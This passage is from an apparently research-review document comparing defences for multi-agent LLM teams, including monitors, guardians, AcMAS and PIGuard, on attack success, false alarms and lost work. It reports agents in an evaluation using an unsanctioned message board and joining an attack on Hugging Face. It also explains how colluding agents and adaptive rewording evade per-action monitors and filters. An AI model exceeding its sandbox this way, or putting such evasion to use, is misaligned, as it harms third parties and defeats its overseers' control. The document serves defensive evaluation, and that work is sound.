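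*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) measures how much damage occurs before an alarm, but for a different problem from attacks on agent teams. In its simulation, 10 to 10,000 clients send requests to a public service. Each request looks harmless, but together the clients can map much of what the service contains. The detectors see only the traffic that reaches the service, not messages between the clients.

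Exposure is the share of the service's test resources that the requests have revealed. It is measured when the alarm goes off for a detected attack and at the end for a missed one. Including missed attacks is important because a detector could otherwise look good by catching a few attacks early.

For example, suppose each of ten attacks would reveal 20% of a service if nobody noticed it. One detector catches a single attack after it has revealed 1% of the service, and misses the other nine. Another catches eight attacks, each after it has revealed 8%, and misses two. If only caught attacks are counted, the first detector looks better, with an average exposure of 1% rather than 8%. Across all ten attacks, however, the average is 18.1% with the first detector and 10.4% with the second, so the second prevents much more exposure even though its alarms come later.

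Tavakkoli and colleagues ran 280 attacks and 160 harmless workloads. They set the alarm thresholds using separate harmless traffic, aiming for false alarms in about 1% of runs. The table shows three of their detectors. Its AUROC values are for whole runs, and its median delays can include only attacks that triggered an alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks detected | False positive rate | Exposure at alarm or end | Median delay |
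|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid without graph | 0.842 | 28.9% | 0.625% | 6.16% | 0.70 s |
| CUSUM | 0.787 | 36.1% | 1.250% | 4.89% | 1.11 s |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 0.752 | 29.3% | 0.625% | 5.69% | 35.74 s |

The detector with the highest AUROC left the most exposure of the three. It combines two signals of suspicious traffic and judges each short window separately. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up weak evidence from one window to the next:

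$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \Lambda_t)$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is positive when the traffic in window $t$ looks more like an attack than normal use. A series of mildly suspicious windows can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single window would. CUSUM's advantage in exposure is only 1.27 percentage points. It also raised false alarms in two of the 160 harmless runs, compared with one for the hybrid detector without graph features.

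Hybrid CUSUM had a median delay about 50 times that of the hybrid detector without graph features, but left slightly less exposure. This may be because it caught large attacks. It detected none of the attacks with 10 or 100 clients, but 85.7% of those with 10,000. Every client sent three requests, so the largest attacks could reveal much more if nobody stopped them. AUROC and the detection rate give small and large attacks the same weight.

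The calibrated thresholds worked poorly on attack patterns that the detectors hadn't seen in training. On those attacks, the hybrid detector without graph features had an AUROC of 0.780 but detected only 6.0%. CUSUM had a lower AUROC, 0.703, but detected 20.5%. Unseen attacks can score higher than normal traffic on average, which keeps AUROC above 0.5, while most still score below the threshold needed to avoid false alarms.

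Tavakkoli and colleagues used scripted clients instead of language-model agents, and a single artificial service. Their detectors raised alarms but never blocked anything, so the exposure figures leave out any delay between an alarm and an effective response. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to agent teams, but the same calculation can be used for them. Let $H_t(r)$ be the harm done in run $t$ by the end of round $r$, and let $\tau_t$ be the round in which the defence raises an alarm. With $T$ runs of $R$ rounds each,

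$$\text{harm at alarm or end} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\big(\min(\tau_t, R)\big)$$

For a missed attack, $\tau_t$ is infinite, so the formula counts all the harm up to round $R$. In a tool attack, $H_t$ could be the number of private records leaked so far. An evaluator would still need to measure harm after the alarm, because infected agents can keep spreading false claims after the defence isolates the attackers.

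## Why less harm may cost useful work

A defence could prevent all harm by shutting the team down, but the team would then do no work. Real defences lose less work, and both correct and false alarms can cause these losses.

### How a defence loses work

The most direct loss comes from removing an agent whose job no other agent can do. Xu and colleagues give the example of three agents that have to name the country where the author behind the film *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first agent identifies J. R. R. Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace, Bloemfontein, and the third identifies its country, South Africa. An attacker plants a false record in the second agent's memory that puts Tolkien's birth in England. If the defence removes that agent, the false claim stops spreading, but the third agent has no birthplace to work from, so the team fails even though the detector was right.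 Removing a healthy look-up agent after a false alarm would do the same damage.

Isolation can also break a path that other agents depend on. Isolating an agent in the middle of a chain stops earlier results from reaching the agents after it, even if the isolated agent had nothing of its own to add.

Other defences leave every agent in place but remove information. Hagag and colleagues tested a "dual-LLM" design, in which one model has the tools and a second model, without tools, summarises their output. The first model sees only the summary, which is meant to keep hidden instructions away from it. The second model is instructed to be concise and avoid long quotations, but an agent fixing a program may need the exact text of a file or an error message.

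A defence may stop legitimate actions. A monitor can block a harmless command because it looks suspicious, and a safety prompt can make an agent refuse a reasonable request.

### When a false alarm costs little

A team with redundant agents can still answer correctly after a false alarm. Suppose eight agents answer the same question with no attacker present. Six choose the right answer, B, and two mistakenly choose C. If the defence removes three of the B agents from the vote, B still wins by three to two.

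A chain of specialists has no such margin. If the team needs all $k$ of its agents, and the defence wrongly removes each with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chain stays intact with probability

$$(1-f)^k$$

Xu and colleagues tested teams of five specialist agents on HotPotQA, each with its own task, such as finding documents, selecting evidence or writing the final answer. G-Safeguard had a false positive rate of 25% in this test, which would leave only 24% of attack-free chains intact. Their own detector had a rate of 5%, which would leave 77% intact.

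In practice, teams with G-Safeguard produced an output for 68% of the HotPotQA tasks, even though many of those runs contained attackers. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for these teams. The false alarms may have clustered in a few runs, or the teams may often have managed without the missing agent.

Retries can also limit the work lost to a false alarm. If a monitor blocks one command and notifies the agent, the agent can look for another way to do the job. A wrongly isolated agent has no similar chance to recover unless the defence later restores its links.

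### Correcting an agent instead of removing it

AcMAS, which Xu and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, tries to keep flagged agents useful. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, AcMAS records a model's activations during attack-free runs. It takes the final layer's activations at the last token of each response, scales them to a common length and averages them. The result is a prototype of normal reasoning.
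2. During a run, it measures each agent's divergence $\delta$, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the agent's activation and the prototype. It flags the agent if $\delta$ exceeds 0.12.
3. A flagged agent writes its response again while AcMAS shifts its activation $h$ towards the prototype $\mu$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \min\left(1, \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12}\right)$$

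The strength of the correction, $\lambda$, depends on how unusual the agent looks. At a divergence of 0.14, $\lambda$ is only 0.09, so a benign agent that barely crosses the threshold should change little. Rewriting the response adds about 12% to the model's generation time.

It is less clear how the correction recovers a right answer. At a divergence of 0.35 or more, $\lambda$ is 1 and the prototype replaces the activation entirely, whatever the question. In the Tolkien example, the correction leaves the false record in place, and the right answer, "Bloemfontein", would have to come from the model's own knowledge or from something else the agent can read. If the poisoned record were the team's only source, shifting the activations presumably couldn't supply the missing fact.

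AcMAS also needs access to the model's internals, so an operator can't use it with a model available only through a company's online service.

The measured results are nevertheless very good. On CommonsenseQA, with agents running on the open model gpt-oss-20b, the team's accuracy was:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 98.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 78.9% |
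| Attack, BlindGuard | 73.5% |
| Attack, AcMAS | 98.6% |

G-Safeguard recovered 63 of the 83 percentage points that the attack had cost, and AcMAS recovered nearly all of them.

### Did isolation cause the shortfall?

Xu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard to isolation. But the three accuracy figures with defences were all measured under attack, so they combine the effects of losing helpful agents and missing attackers.

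Xu and colleagues don't report $C_{\text{on}}$, which would help separate them. They varied the share of compromised agents from 0% to 40%, so their experiments seem to have included clean runs with a defence on, but they averaged the results across attack levels.

The table uses their other measurements as a rough check, comparing the accuracy each defence failed to recover with its attack success rate and the share of tasks for which the team produced no output. For HotPotQA, accuracy means an exact match with the reference answer.

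| Test | Defence | Shortfall from clean accuracy, points | ASR, % | Tasks with no output, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | G-Safeguard | 20.0 | 19 | 11 |
| CommonsenseQA | BlindGuard | 25.4 | 25 | 19 |
| CommonsenseQA | AcMAS | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| GSM8K | G-Safeguard | 18.9 | 17 | 10 |
| GSM8K | BlindGuard | 24.7 | 23 | 16 |
| GSM8K | AcMAS | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| HotPotQA | G-Safeguard | 26.6 | 15 | 32 |
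| HotPotQA | BlindGuard | 28.9 | 33 | 34 |
| HotPotQA | AcMAS | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |

On CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, the shortfall is within two points of the attack success rate for every defence. We would expect roughly this if most of the lost answers came from attacks that got past the defence and few came from isolation. On HotPotQA, however, the team with G-Safeguard lost 26.6 points although only 15% of attacks succeeded, and it produced no output for about a third of the tasks. Isolation is a more plausible cause there, because each agent has its own job.

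This check can't settle the matter, because the measures can't be treated as separate shares of the same set of cases. Without a defence, the CommonsenseQA attack succeeded in 91% of cases and the team was right in 16.1%. These add up to 107%, so either some cases counted as both a successful attack and a right answer, or the two figures cover different cases. With G-Safeguard, the attack success rate and the share of tasks without an output add up to 30%, but only 21.1% of answers were wrong or missing.

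A more direct test kept AcMAS's detector and changed only what happened to the agents it flagged. On HotPotQA, replacing correction with isolation cut the completion rate from 98% to 68% and raised the attack success rate from 5% to 15%. Because the detector was the same, a difference in missed attackers can't explain the drop in completion. This is the best evidence for Xu and colleagues' view, although the completion rate counts any final output, right or wrong.

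The 68% and 15% in that test exactly match G-Safeguard's figures on HotPotQA, even though G-Safeguard's detector is much worse. It misses 21% of attackers and flags 25% of benign agents, against about 5% each for AcMAS. If false alarms were causing many tasks to fail, the team should have completed more tasks when isolation used the better detector. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that removing the attackers may have caused much of the loss in completed tasks.

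Two other versions of AcMAS kept correction but had less precise detectors. Precision fell from 0.96 to 0.85 in one and 0.88 in the other, yet completion stayed at 98% and the attack success rate at 5%. A moderate number of extra false alarms therefore did not visibly worsen either measure when the system used correction.

A defence that flags many benign agents might cost a team useful work. When Xu and colleagues built the AcMAS prototype from CommonsenseQA and applied it to the InjecAgent tool tasks, it flagged every benign agent. Adding 100 attack-free examples from the new tasks to the 100 old ones didn't help. With 200 new examples, the false positive rate fell to 16%, and with 300 it fell to 7%. They say that an operator who knows the task has changed can rebuild the prototype from just 50 to 100 new examples. They don't report task accuracy during this change, so it is unknown how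 much work a team loses when AcMAS corrects every benign agent.

### Paired runs in ORBIT

Hagag and colleagues' ORBIT framework provides the missing clean runs by evaluating every combination of team, defence and task type twice on the same set-up, once with an attack and once without.

Their clearest results on the loss of useful work come from multi-issue coding, the test in which a compromised agent tries to slip a vulnerability into a shared software project. The agents run on GPT-5.4, and each percentage comes from 50 tasks.

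| Defence | Task success, no attack | Task success, attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 56.0 | 72 |
| Safety prompt | 62.5 | 58.5 | 64 |
| Monitor | 52.0 | 58.0 | 12 |
| Guardian | 57.5 | 55.5 | 12 |
| Dual-LLM | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48 |

The attack has almost no effect on task success, because the compromised agent is instructed to fix its assigned issue properly as cover for the vulnerability it adds. Blocking the attack therefore recovers almost no accuracy. A defence may still improve the team's work by some other means, or make it worse.

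Hagag and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without the dual-LLM defence and found that it lowered task accuracy by 9.2 percentage points (interval 4.5 to 14.0) when no attack was running. They attribute the loss to the summaries, which leave the acting model with poorer information, so it occurs whether or not the team is under attack.

A defence that loses more useful work doesn't necessarily stop more attacks. Cleaning up tool output lost useful work but gave less protection than the monitor, because the compromised agent's harmful instructions are in its own prompt, and cleaning up tool output doesn't remove them.

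### When agents can retry

The monitor is a small model, GPT-5 Nano, that gives each message and tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1 without seeing the rest of the conversation. It blocks anything that scores at least 0.5. A blocked tool call doesn't run, and the agent receives a notice that the monitor blocked it. The guardian works the same way but also reads the agent's earlier messages.

In the clean coding runs, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 14 of 50 tasks, or 28%. Hagag and colleagues found that agents recovered by trying another approach. Task success was 3.5 points lower than without the monitor, but the interval ran from a loss of 9.0 points to a gain of 2.0. The experiment therefore showed no measurable loss, but the true loss could be nearly as large as the one the dual-LLM defence caused.

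Raising the threshold reduces the false blocks but lets more attacks through.

| Threshold | False blocks, monitor | ASR, monitor | False blocks, guardian | ASR, guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 12% | 31 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20% | 5 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 30% | 4 | 32% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor made only three false blocks in the 50 clean tasks, but successful attacks rose from six to 15 in the 50 attacked runs. Task success in the clean runs was 59.5%, 4 points higher than the undefended team's, but the interval for this difference also included zero.

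The value of the higher threshold depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a compromised agent, and the measured rates still hold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would then add about 480 false blocks and prevent 0.18 successful attacks per 1,000 tasks, or about 2,700 extra false blocks for each successful attack prevented. That could be worthwhile if a block delayed a task by only a few seconds and a successful attack could expose customer data, but not if each block ended the task.

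### Two results from single agents

Losses were larger in two tests of single agents. These tests leave out the effects of teamwork, but they measure the same trade-off between stopping attacks and completing legitimate tasks.

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small language model for cybersecurity work that includes a fast classifier. The classifier answers questions such as "is this request an attack?" without generating text, and can pass uncertain cases to the full model. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using agents described earlier, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded against the model alone, and it completed 23 of 32 benign tasks. With the classifier as a guard, four attacks succeeded, but the model completed 13 benign tasks.

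The guard therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded, but reduced the number of tasks the agent could do from 23 to 13. If one request in 100 contained an attack and these rates held, the agent would complete about 165 fewer legitimate tasks for every attack the guard stopped. On LivePI, another set of prompt-injection tests, the guarded model made 26 unwanted tool requests in 165 cases, down from 29 without the guard, and completed 118 tasks, down from 136.

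The loss isn't inevitable for AgentDojo tasks. In the same tests, seven attacks succeeded against a larger, 30-billion-parameter model without the guard, three more than against the guarded small model. But the larger model completed 29 benign tasks, more than twice as many. An operator might get a better balance by paying for a more capable agent than by putting a strict guard around a weak one, though it would cost more to run.

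The other result concerns agents that use websites. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, prove the user is human or allow notifications. Clicking the pop-up's button opens the attacker's page or starts a malicious download. An agent counts as compromised if it completes the harmful step, for example by typing into the fake sign-in form.

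Researchers retrained a detector called WARD on their own attack pages and tested it with two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only screenshots, while a browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. To test for false alarms, they kept the pop-ups but replaced the instructions with legitimate notices and removed the malicious links.

| Measure | Agent | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
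|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise rate | Computer-use | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromise rate | Browser-use | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups | Computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups | Browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |

Retraining ended the compromises, but the detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. It raised false alarms on 42% to 46% of harmless pop-ups from a different benchmark, where the original detector had raised none. The original compromise rates match those from the tests with fixed attack pages, so the drop to zero probably doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who redesigned the pages to evade it.

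These false alarms stop useful work because an alarm ends the run, so the agent can't retry. Suppose a task takes an agent through five pages, each with a one-in-ten chance of showing a harmless pop-up. If false alarms are independent and happen only on those pop-ups, the retrained detector would end 18% of legitimate tasks for a computer-use agent and 33% for a browser-use agent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DeAction, a guard that checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. On clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and five of 60 with the computer-use agent. It lowered the compromise rate from 89.3% to 70.4% for the browser-use agent and from 92.0% to 60.9% for the computer-use agent. The browser-use agent had far more false alarms and got less protection, so a high false alarm rate can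 mean that the guard is poorly suited to the agent.

### Protection at little cost

The trade-off is common but not inevitable. Hagag and colleagues also tested teams of web-browsing agents that ran on Qwen3-235B and received harmful requests from their users. Prompting the agents to watch for threats cut the attack success rate from 36% to 7%, while the completion rate for benign tasks barely changed, from 94.2% to 94.1%. In this case, once warned, the agents could tell most harmful requests from ordinary ones, so they could refuse the harmful ones and still complete nearly as many benign tasks.

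The monitor gave similar protection in the same test, with an attack success rate of 10%, but the agents completed 44 of 52 benign tasks (84.6%), compared with 49 without a defence. A difference of five tasks could be chance. If the drop is real, it may be because the browsing agents had less room to recover from false blocks. They had at most 15 turns in most tasks, while the coding agents had up to 100.

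## How the choice of attack changes all three results

AUROC, attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy under attack each describe how a defence performs against one particular attack, so all three can change when the attack changes, even if the defence stays the same. If $\text{ASR}(d, a)$ is the attack success rate when defence $d$ faces attack $a$, then a single reported ASR is one value of this function.

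The choice of attack doesn't directly change clean accuracy, because evaluators measure it with no attack running. A new attack can still affect it indirectly if the operator retunes the defence in response. That happened with the retrained WARD detector, which stopped every pop-up attack in its test but raised many more false alarms.

A real attack can differ from the tested one because it is of another kind, because several attackers cooperate, or because the attacker adapts to the defence.

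### Another kind of attack

Hagag and colleagues tested the same four defences against several attacks using ORBIT, their framework for paired runs with and without an attack. The table shows attack success rates in percent. In the first two columns, a user makes a harmful request, and in the last two, the attackers are agents on a coding team.

| Defence | Harmful browsing request | Request for malware | One compromised coder | Two colluding coders |
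|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 11 | 72 | 30 |
| Safety prompt | 7 | 0 | 64 | 40 |
| Monitor | 10 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Guardian | 9 | 0 | 12 | 34 |
| Dual-LLM | 9 | 9 | 48 | 24 |

The safety prompt had the lowest attack success rate of the four on harmful browsing requests. Against a compromised coder, its rate was 64%, which is not clearly different from the 72% without a defence. A plausible explanation is that a warning can help an ordinary agent recognise a bad request, but a compromised agent already has instructions to do harm.

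Attacks from the same category can also give different results. The dual-LLM design cut the success rate of harmful browsing requests by three-quarters but made little difference to malware requests, although both come from the user.

Some of the differences between columns come from the models and tasks, because Hagag and colleagues ran each scenario on the model most susceptible to attack in it. The last two columns are easier to compare because both come from the same kind of shared coding project.

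### Attackers that cooperate

The monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised coder from 72% to 12%, but a colluding pair succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own, and the monitor judges one action at a time. The guardian did no better, even though it also reads earlier messages.

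Each rate comes from 50 runs, so the monitor could have raised or lowered the colluders' success rate by up to about 18 percentage points without the test showing it. The monitor is very unlikely to have affected the colluders as much as it affected the single attacker, whose success rate fell by 60 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two effects is 40 to 80 points.

The monitor cut the other attack's success rate from 72% to 12% but left collusion's at 30%. An evaluator who tested the monitor only against the attack that was more successful on an undefended team would have missed the larger remaining risk, which was collusion.

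Cooperation between malicious agents can also change which defence does better. In May 2026, Luo and colleagues compared two malicious agents that acted independently with two that coordinated their arguments. Each team had five agents linked in a tree. The agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. The ASR here is the targeted rate for the team's final answer.

In undefended teams, cooperation between attackers lowered average accuracy from 35.67% to 30.33% and raised the average attack success rate from 61.42% to 67.19%. Luo and colleagues call the fall in accuracy a relative drop of 5.34%, but it is 5.34 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. The fall averaged 11.6 points with GPT-5-Nano, 3.3 with Qwen-Plus and 1.2 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The GPT-3.5-Turbo teams got only 18% of questions right against independent attackers, so they had little accuracy left to lose.

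The next table shows results averaged over all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. STAR, Luo and colleagues' own defence, corrects false sentences and excludes flagged agents from the vote.

| Defence | Accuracy, independent attackers | Accuracy, cooperating attackers | ASR, independent attackers | ASR, cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 67.2 |
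| BlindGuard | 55.9 | 48.2 | 38.3 | 46.4 |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5 | 59.3 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| STAR | 70.0 | 69.6 | 19.1 | 19.2 |

Task accuracy was nearly the same with BlindGuard and G-Safeguard against independent attackers, but 11 points higher with G-Safeguard against cooperating ones. On CommonsenseQA with GPT-5-Nano, switching from independent to cooperating attackers lowered accuracy from 46.75% to 28.75% with BlindGuard and raised it from 34.25% to 45.25% with G-Safeguard. This reversed which defence did better, both on accuracy and on attack success rate. Each figure comes from 400 questions, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

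In seven of the nine combinations, though, the same defence was ahead against both attacks, and the only other reversal involved gaps of about one point in accuracy. BlindGuard's losses came mostly with GPT-5-Nano, where its accuracy fell by 18 to 22 points on every question set. With the other two models, its accuracy never changed by more than 6 points. One possible cause of the losses is that BlindGuard flags agents that are unlike their team, and attackers that echo each other may look less unusual. It is unclear why this would matter mainly for GPT-5-Nano.

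STAR's averages hardly changed. But Luo and colleagues designed both STAR and the cooperative attack, so an attack by another group would be a harder test. They also report that STAR's "detection accuracy", which they define as recall, is above 70% throughout. Recall doesn't count false alarms.

### Different kinds of collusion

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, March 2026) distinguishes three kinds of collusion by the attackers' goal. In false consensus, the attackers make it look as if agents agree on a wrong answer. In targeted suppression, they try to discredit one benign agent. In group exclusion, they reject all proposals from agents outside their group. The default team again has two attackers among five agents.

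In the headline result, collusion raises the attack success rate by up to 15% compared with the same number of attackers acting separately. The published averages vary more widely, with collusion raising the rate by 0.4 to 19.2 percentage points over the stronger of two individual attacks on each model. On MMLU, however, group exclusion, a form of collusion, succeeded less often than individual misinformation with all three models.

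Another reason for caution is that Tao and colleagues report two sets of results for what appear to be the same tests, on DeepSeek-V3.1 teams in which every agent can message every other. The average success rate for false consensus is 46.4% in one set and 53.6% in the other, and for targeted suppression it is 42.8% and 57.2%. These differences of 7 to 14 points are about as large as the effect they attribute to collusion.

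The GroupGuard defence tracks which agents support or question one another, gives suspicious agents test questions meant to expose malicious intentions, and cuts the outgoing links of those that fail. Its average detection accuracy reached 88.0% for group exclusion with DeepSeek-V3.1. With Qwen3-235B, it was 85.4% for group exclusion but 71.2% for false consensus, so detection also depends on the kind of collusion.

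G-Safeguard did nearly as well as GroupGuard, although it wasn't designed for collusion. Across the nine combinations of model and attack, its average detection accuracy ranged from 0.9 points above GroupGuard's to 2.4 points below.

Detection accuracy is a different measure from AUROC, and a defence that scores high on it can still raise a fair number of false alarms. Against false consensus attacks on MMLU, GroupGuard had a precision of 78.3% and a recall of 88.8% with two attackers among five agents, which means it flagged about 16% of benign agents.

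The effect on task accuracy is harder to judge. For teams of 20 agents with GroupGuard running, Tao and colleagues report accuracies of 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%, one for each kind of collusion. They report the same three figures as average detection accuracies for teams of five with DeepSeek-V3.1. This may be a coincidence, but three exact matches suggest that one measure was reported in place of the other.

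### When most agents are not benign

Cooperation creates another problem for detectors that use the team itself as the standard of normal behaviour. XG-Guard, for example, relies on most agents being benign, an assumption that Pan and colleagues describe as common in anomaly detection without labelled examples.

In the earlier eight-agent example, BlindGuard's scores swapped once most of the team argued for D. XG-Guard's measure, the distance from the team's average, can fail in the same way. Suppose every malicious agent's answer has the vector $u$, every benign agent's answer has the vector $v$, and a share $m$ of the team is malicious. The team's average is $p = mu + (1-m)v$, so the distances from it are

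$$\|u - p\| = (1-m)\,\|u - v\|, \qquad \|v - p\| = m\,\|u - v\|$$

If fewer than half the agents are malicious ($m < 1/2$), they are farther from the average than the other agents, and the AUROC is 1. If exactly half are malicious, all the scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5. If more than half are malicious, the order reverses and the AUROC is 0.

The detector may fail even when most agents are benign, if the benign agents disagree. Suppose three attackers in a team of eight write the same answer to an open-ended question, while the five benign agents write five unrelated ones. If the vectors for the different answers all have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the attackers are closer to the average than any benign agent, and the AUROC is again 0. The detector therefore depends on the benign agents resembling one another as well as outnumbering the attackers. They are likely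 to resemble one another on multiple-choice questions, because benign agents tend to agree on the right answer.

The main tests of these detectors all start with a benign majority, as they corrupt three agents of eight or two of five.

An incident in July 2026 shows that misbehaving agents can outnumber the others in a group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the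 attack.

These agents differed from the teams that researchers have used to test the defences. OpenAI had not given them a shared task or planned any links between them, and no outside attacker had corrupted a few of them. The investigation also didn't test anomaly detectors, so any lesson about such detectors is an inference.

A detector's result would probably depend on which agents it compared. Of the board's 1,200 users, 700 (58%) joined the attack, so in the simple two-vector case a detector would rank the agents that stayed out of it as more suspicious. The same 700 were at most a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, and they might have stood out clearly in that larger group.

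The counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues say their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

A detector can compare agents with a record of earlier, attack-free runs, as AcMAS does, instead of relying on the current majority. It then needs a record that fits the task.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

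In most of the tests described so far, the attack stays the same whatever the defence does, but a real attacker can try something else after a failure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes for single agents that read untrusted data. Its adaptive attacker doesn't know which defence is running and sees only whether its attempts succeed.

One of the defences, PIGuard, is a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool output before the agent reads it. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro on AgentDojo, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases when PIGuard was on. But clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent completed 31 of 57 user tasks instead of 51. The adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more than the fixed attack achieved against the same model with no defence.

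PIGuard gave some protection against the adaptive attack. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 28.0%. If only the fixed attack had been tested, PIGuard would have appeared to stop every attack.

Adaptation also changed the order of the defences. These are attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini, in percent.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
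| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 |

PIGuard was the best of the four defences against the fixed attack but third against the adaptive one. DRIFT, which came first against the adaptive attack, mainly limits what the agent may do, while the other three clean the text the agent reads. An attacker can reword text to get past a filter, but rewording may not help if the defence forbids the harmful action.

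Other defences that restrict actions also held up well against adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues found that adaptation did not restore the attack's success against Progent. They argue that rewording an attack can't get it past CaMeL or ROPE, which track where information came from, provided the operator has specified their rules correctly. Progent and ROPE lowered clean accuracy on AgentDojo by at most 7 points. On the more open-ended tasks of AgentDyn, however, Progent lowered the clean accuracy of the two tested models from 46.7% and 36.7% to below 7%.

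The mix of tasks also affects the result. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to a document or web page. The second figure is rather uncertain because it is based on only 24 cases from four user tasks, but other filters showed the same pattern.

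An adaptive test doesn't necessarily find the worst attack. Allowing more attempts against PIGuard raised the attack success rate from 26.0% to 30.8%. In some other cases the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one, partly because Ma and colleagues required it to differ from the attacks it started from. An evaluator with success rates for both attacks should treat the higher one as the better guide to the risk.

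Researchers know less about adaptive attackers inside teams. Hagag and colleagues say that their fixed attacks probably make defences look more effective than they are, and Tao and colleagues leave attackers that disguise their behaviour to future work. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (ICML 2026) finds that detectors based on text embeddings, which G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard also use, fail when malicious and benign messages look alike. If the scores for the two groups overlapped completely, AUROC would fall to 0.5, however high it had been against a more obvious attack.

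### The case for fixed attacks

Fixed attacks still have practical advantages. They take less work, because an evaluator runs each case once instead of searching for a new attack against every defence. Other researchers can repeat them exactly. Every defence also faces the same attack, so a difference between two defences' results can't be due to a more skilful attacker.

A fixed attack also gives a lower bound on the harm that a capable attacker could do. If $a_0$ is the fixed attack and $A$ is the set of attacks available to the attacker, including $a_0$, then

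$$\max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(d, a) \;\geq\; \text{ASR}(d, a_0)$$

The attacker can always use the fixed attack $a_0$, so the worst case is at least as bad as the fixed test suggests, apart from sampling error. A defence that fails this test has a real weakness, even if no adaptive attack has been tried. The test gives a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate and an upper bound on worst-case AUROC and accuracy under attack.

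These bounds apply to the worst attack, and average harm in practice could be lower if most attackers are unskilled. They also don't show which of two defences is safer. PIGuard's lower bound of 0.0% was below DRIFT's 2.6%, but PIGuard let through more than four times as many adaptive attacks.

Ma and colleagues cite work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defences, and often human help, succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. They object that these stronger tests are neither reproducible nor scalable. As a compromise, they fix the attacker's procedure and number of attempts but let the text of the attack change. Two defences then face different attacks, but the attacker puts the same effort into defeating each one.

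## Comparing defences on the three measures together

An operator choosing between defences may have an attack success rate for each attack tested, task accuracy with and without an attack, and an AUROC for each detector. The simplest way to choose is to discard any defence that another beats on every measure. If several remain, the operator can combine the numbers into one score, or put a price on harm and lost work and compare the defences' expected costs.

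### Dominance

One defence dominates another if it is no worse on either attack success rate or clean accuracy, and better on at least one. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding how much useful work is worth losing to prevent an attack.

The table applies it to Hagag and colleagues' coding test with one compromised agent. Each threshold counts as a separate option because the operator has to pick one. The figures are percentages.

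| Option | Task success, no attack | ASR | Dominated by, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt | 62.5 | 64 | None |
| Monitor, threshold 0.9 | 59.5 | 30 | None |
| Guardian, threshold 0.9 | 59.5 | 32 | Monitor, 0.9 |
| Monitor, threshold 0.8 | 58.0 | 20 | None |
| Guardian, threshold 0.5 | 57.5 | 12 | None |
| No defence | 55.5 | 72 | Safety prompt |
| Guardian, threshold 0.8 | 55.0 | 24 | Monitor, 0.8 |
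| Monitor, threshold 0.5 | 52.0 | 12 | Guardian, 0.5 |
| Dual-LLM | 46.5 | 48 | Monitor, 0.5 |

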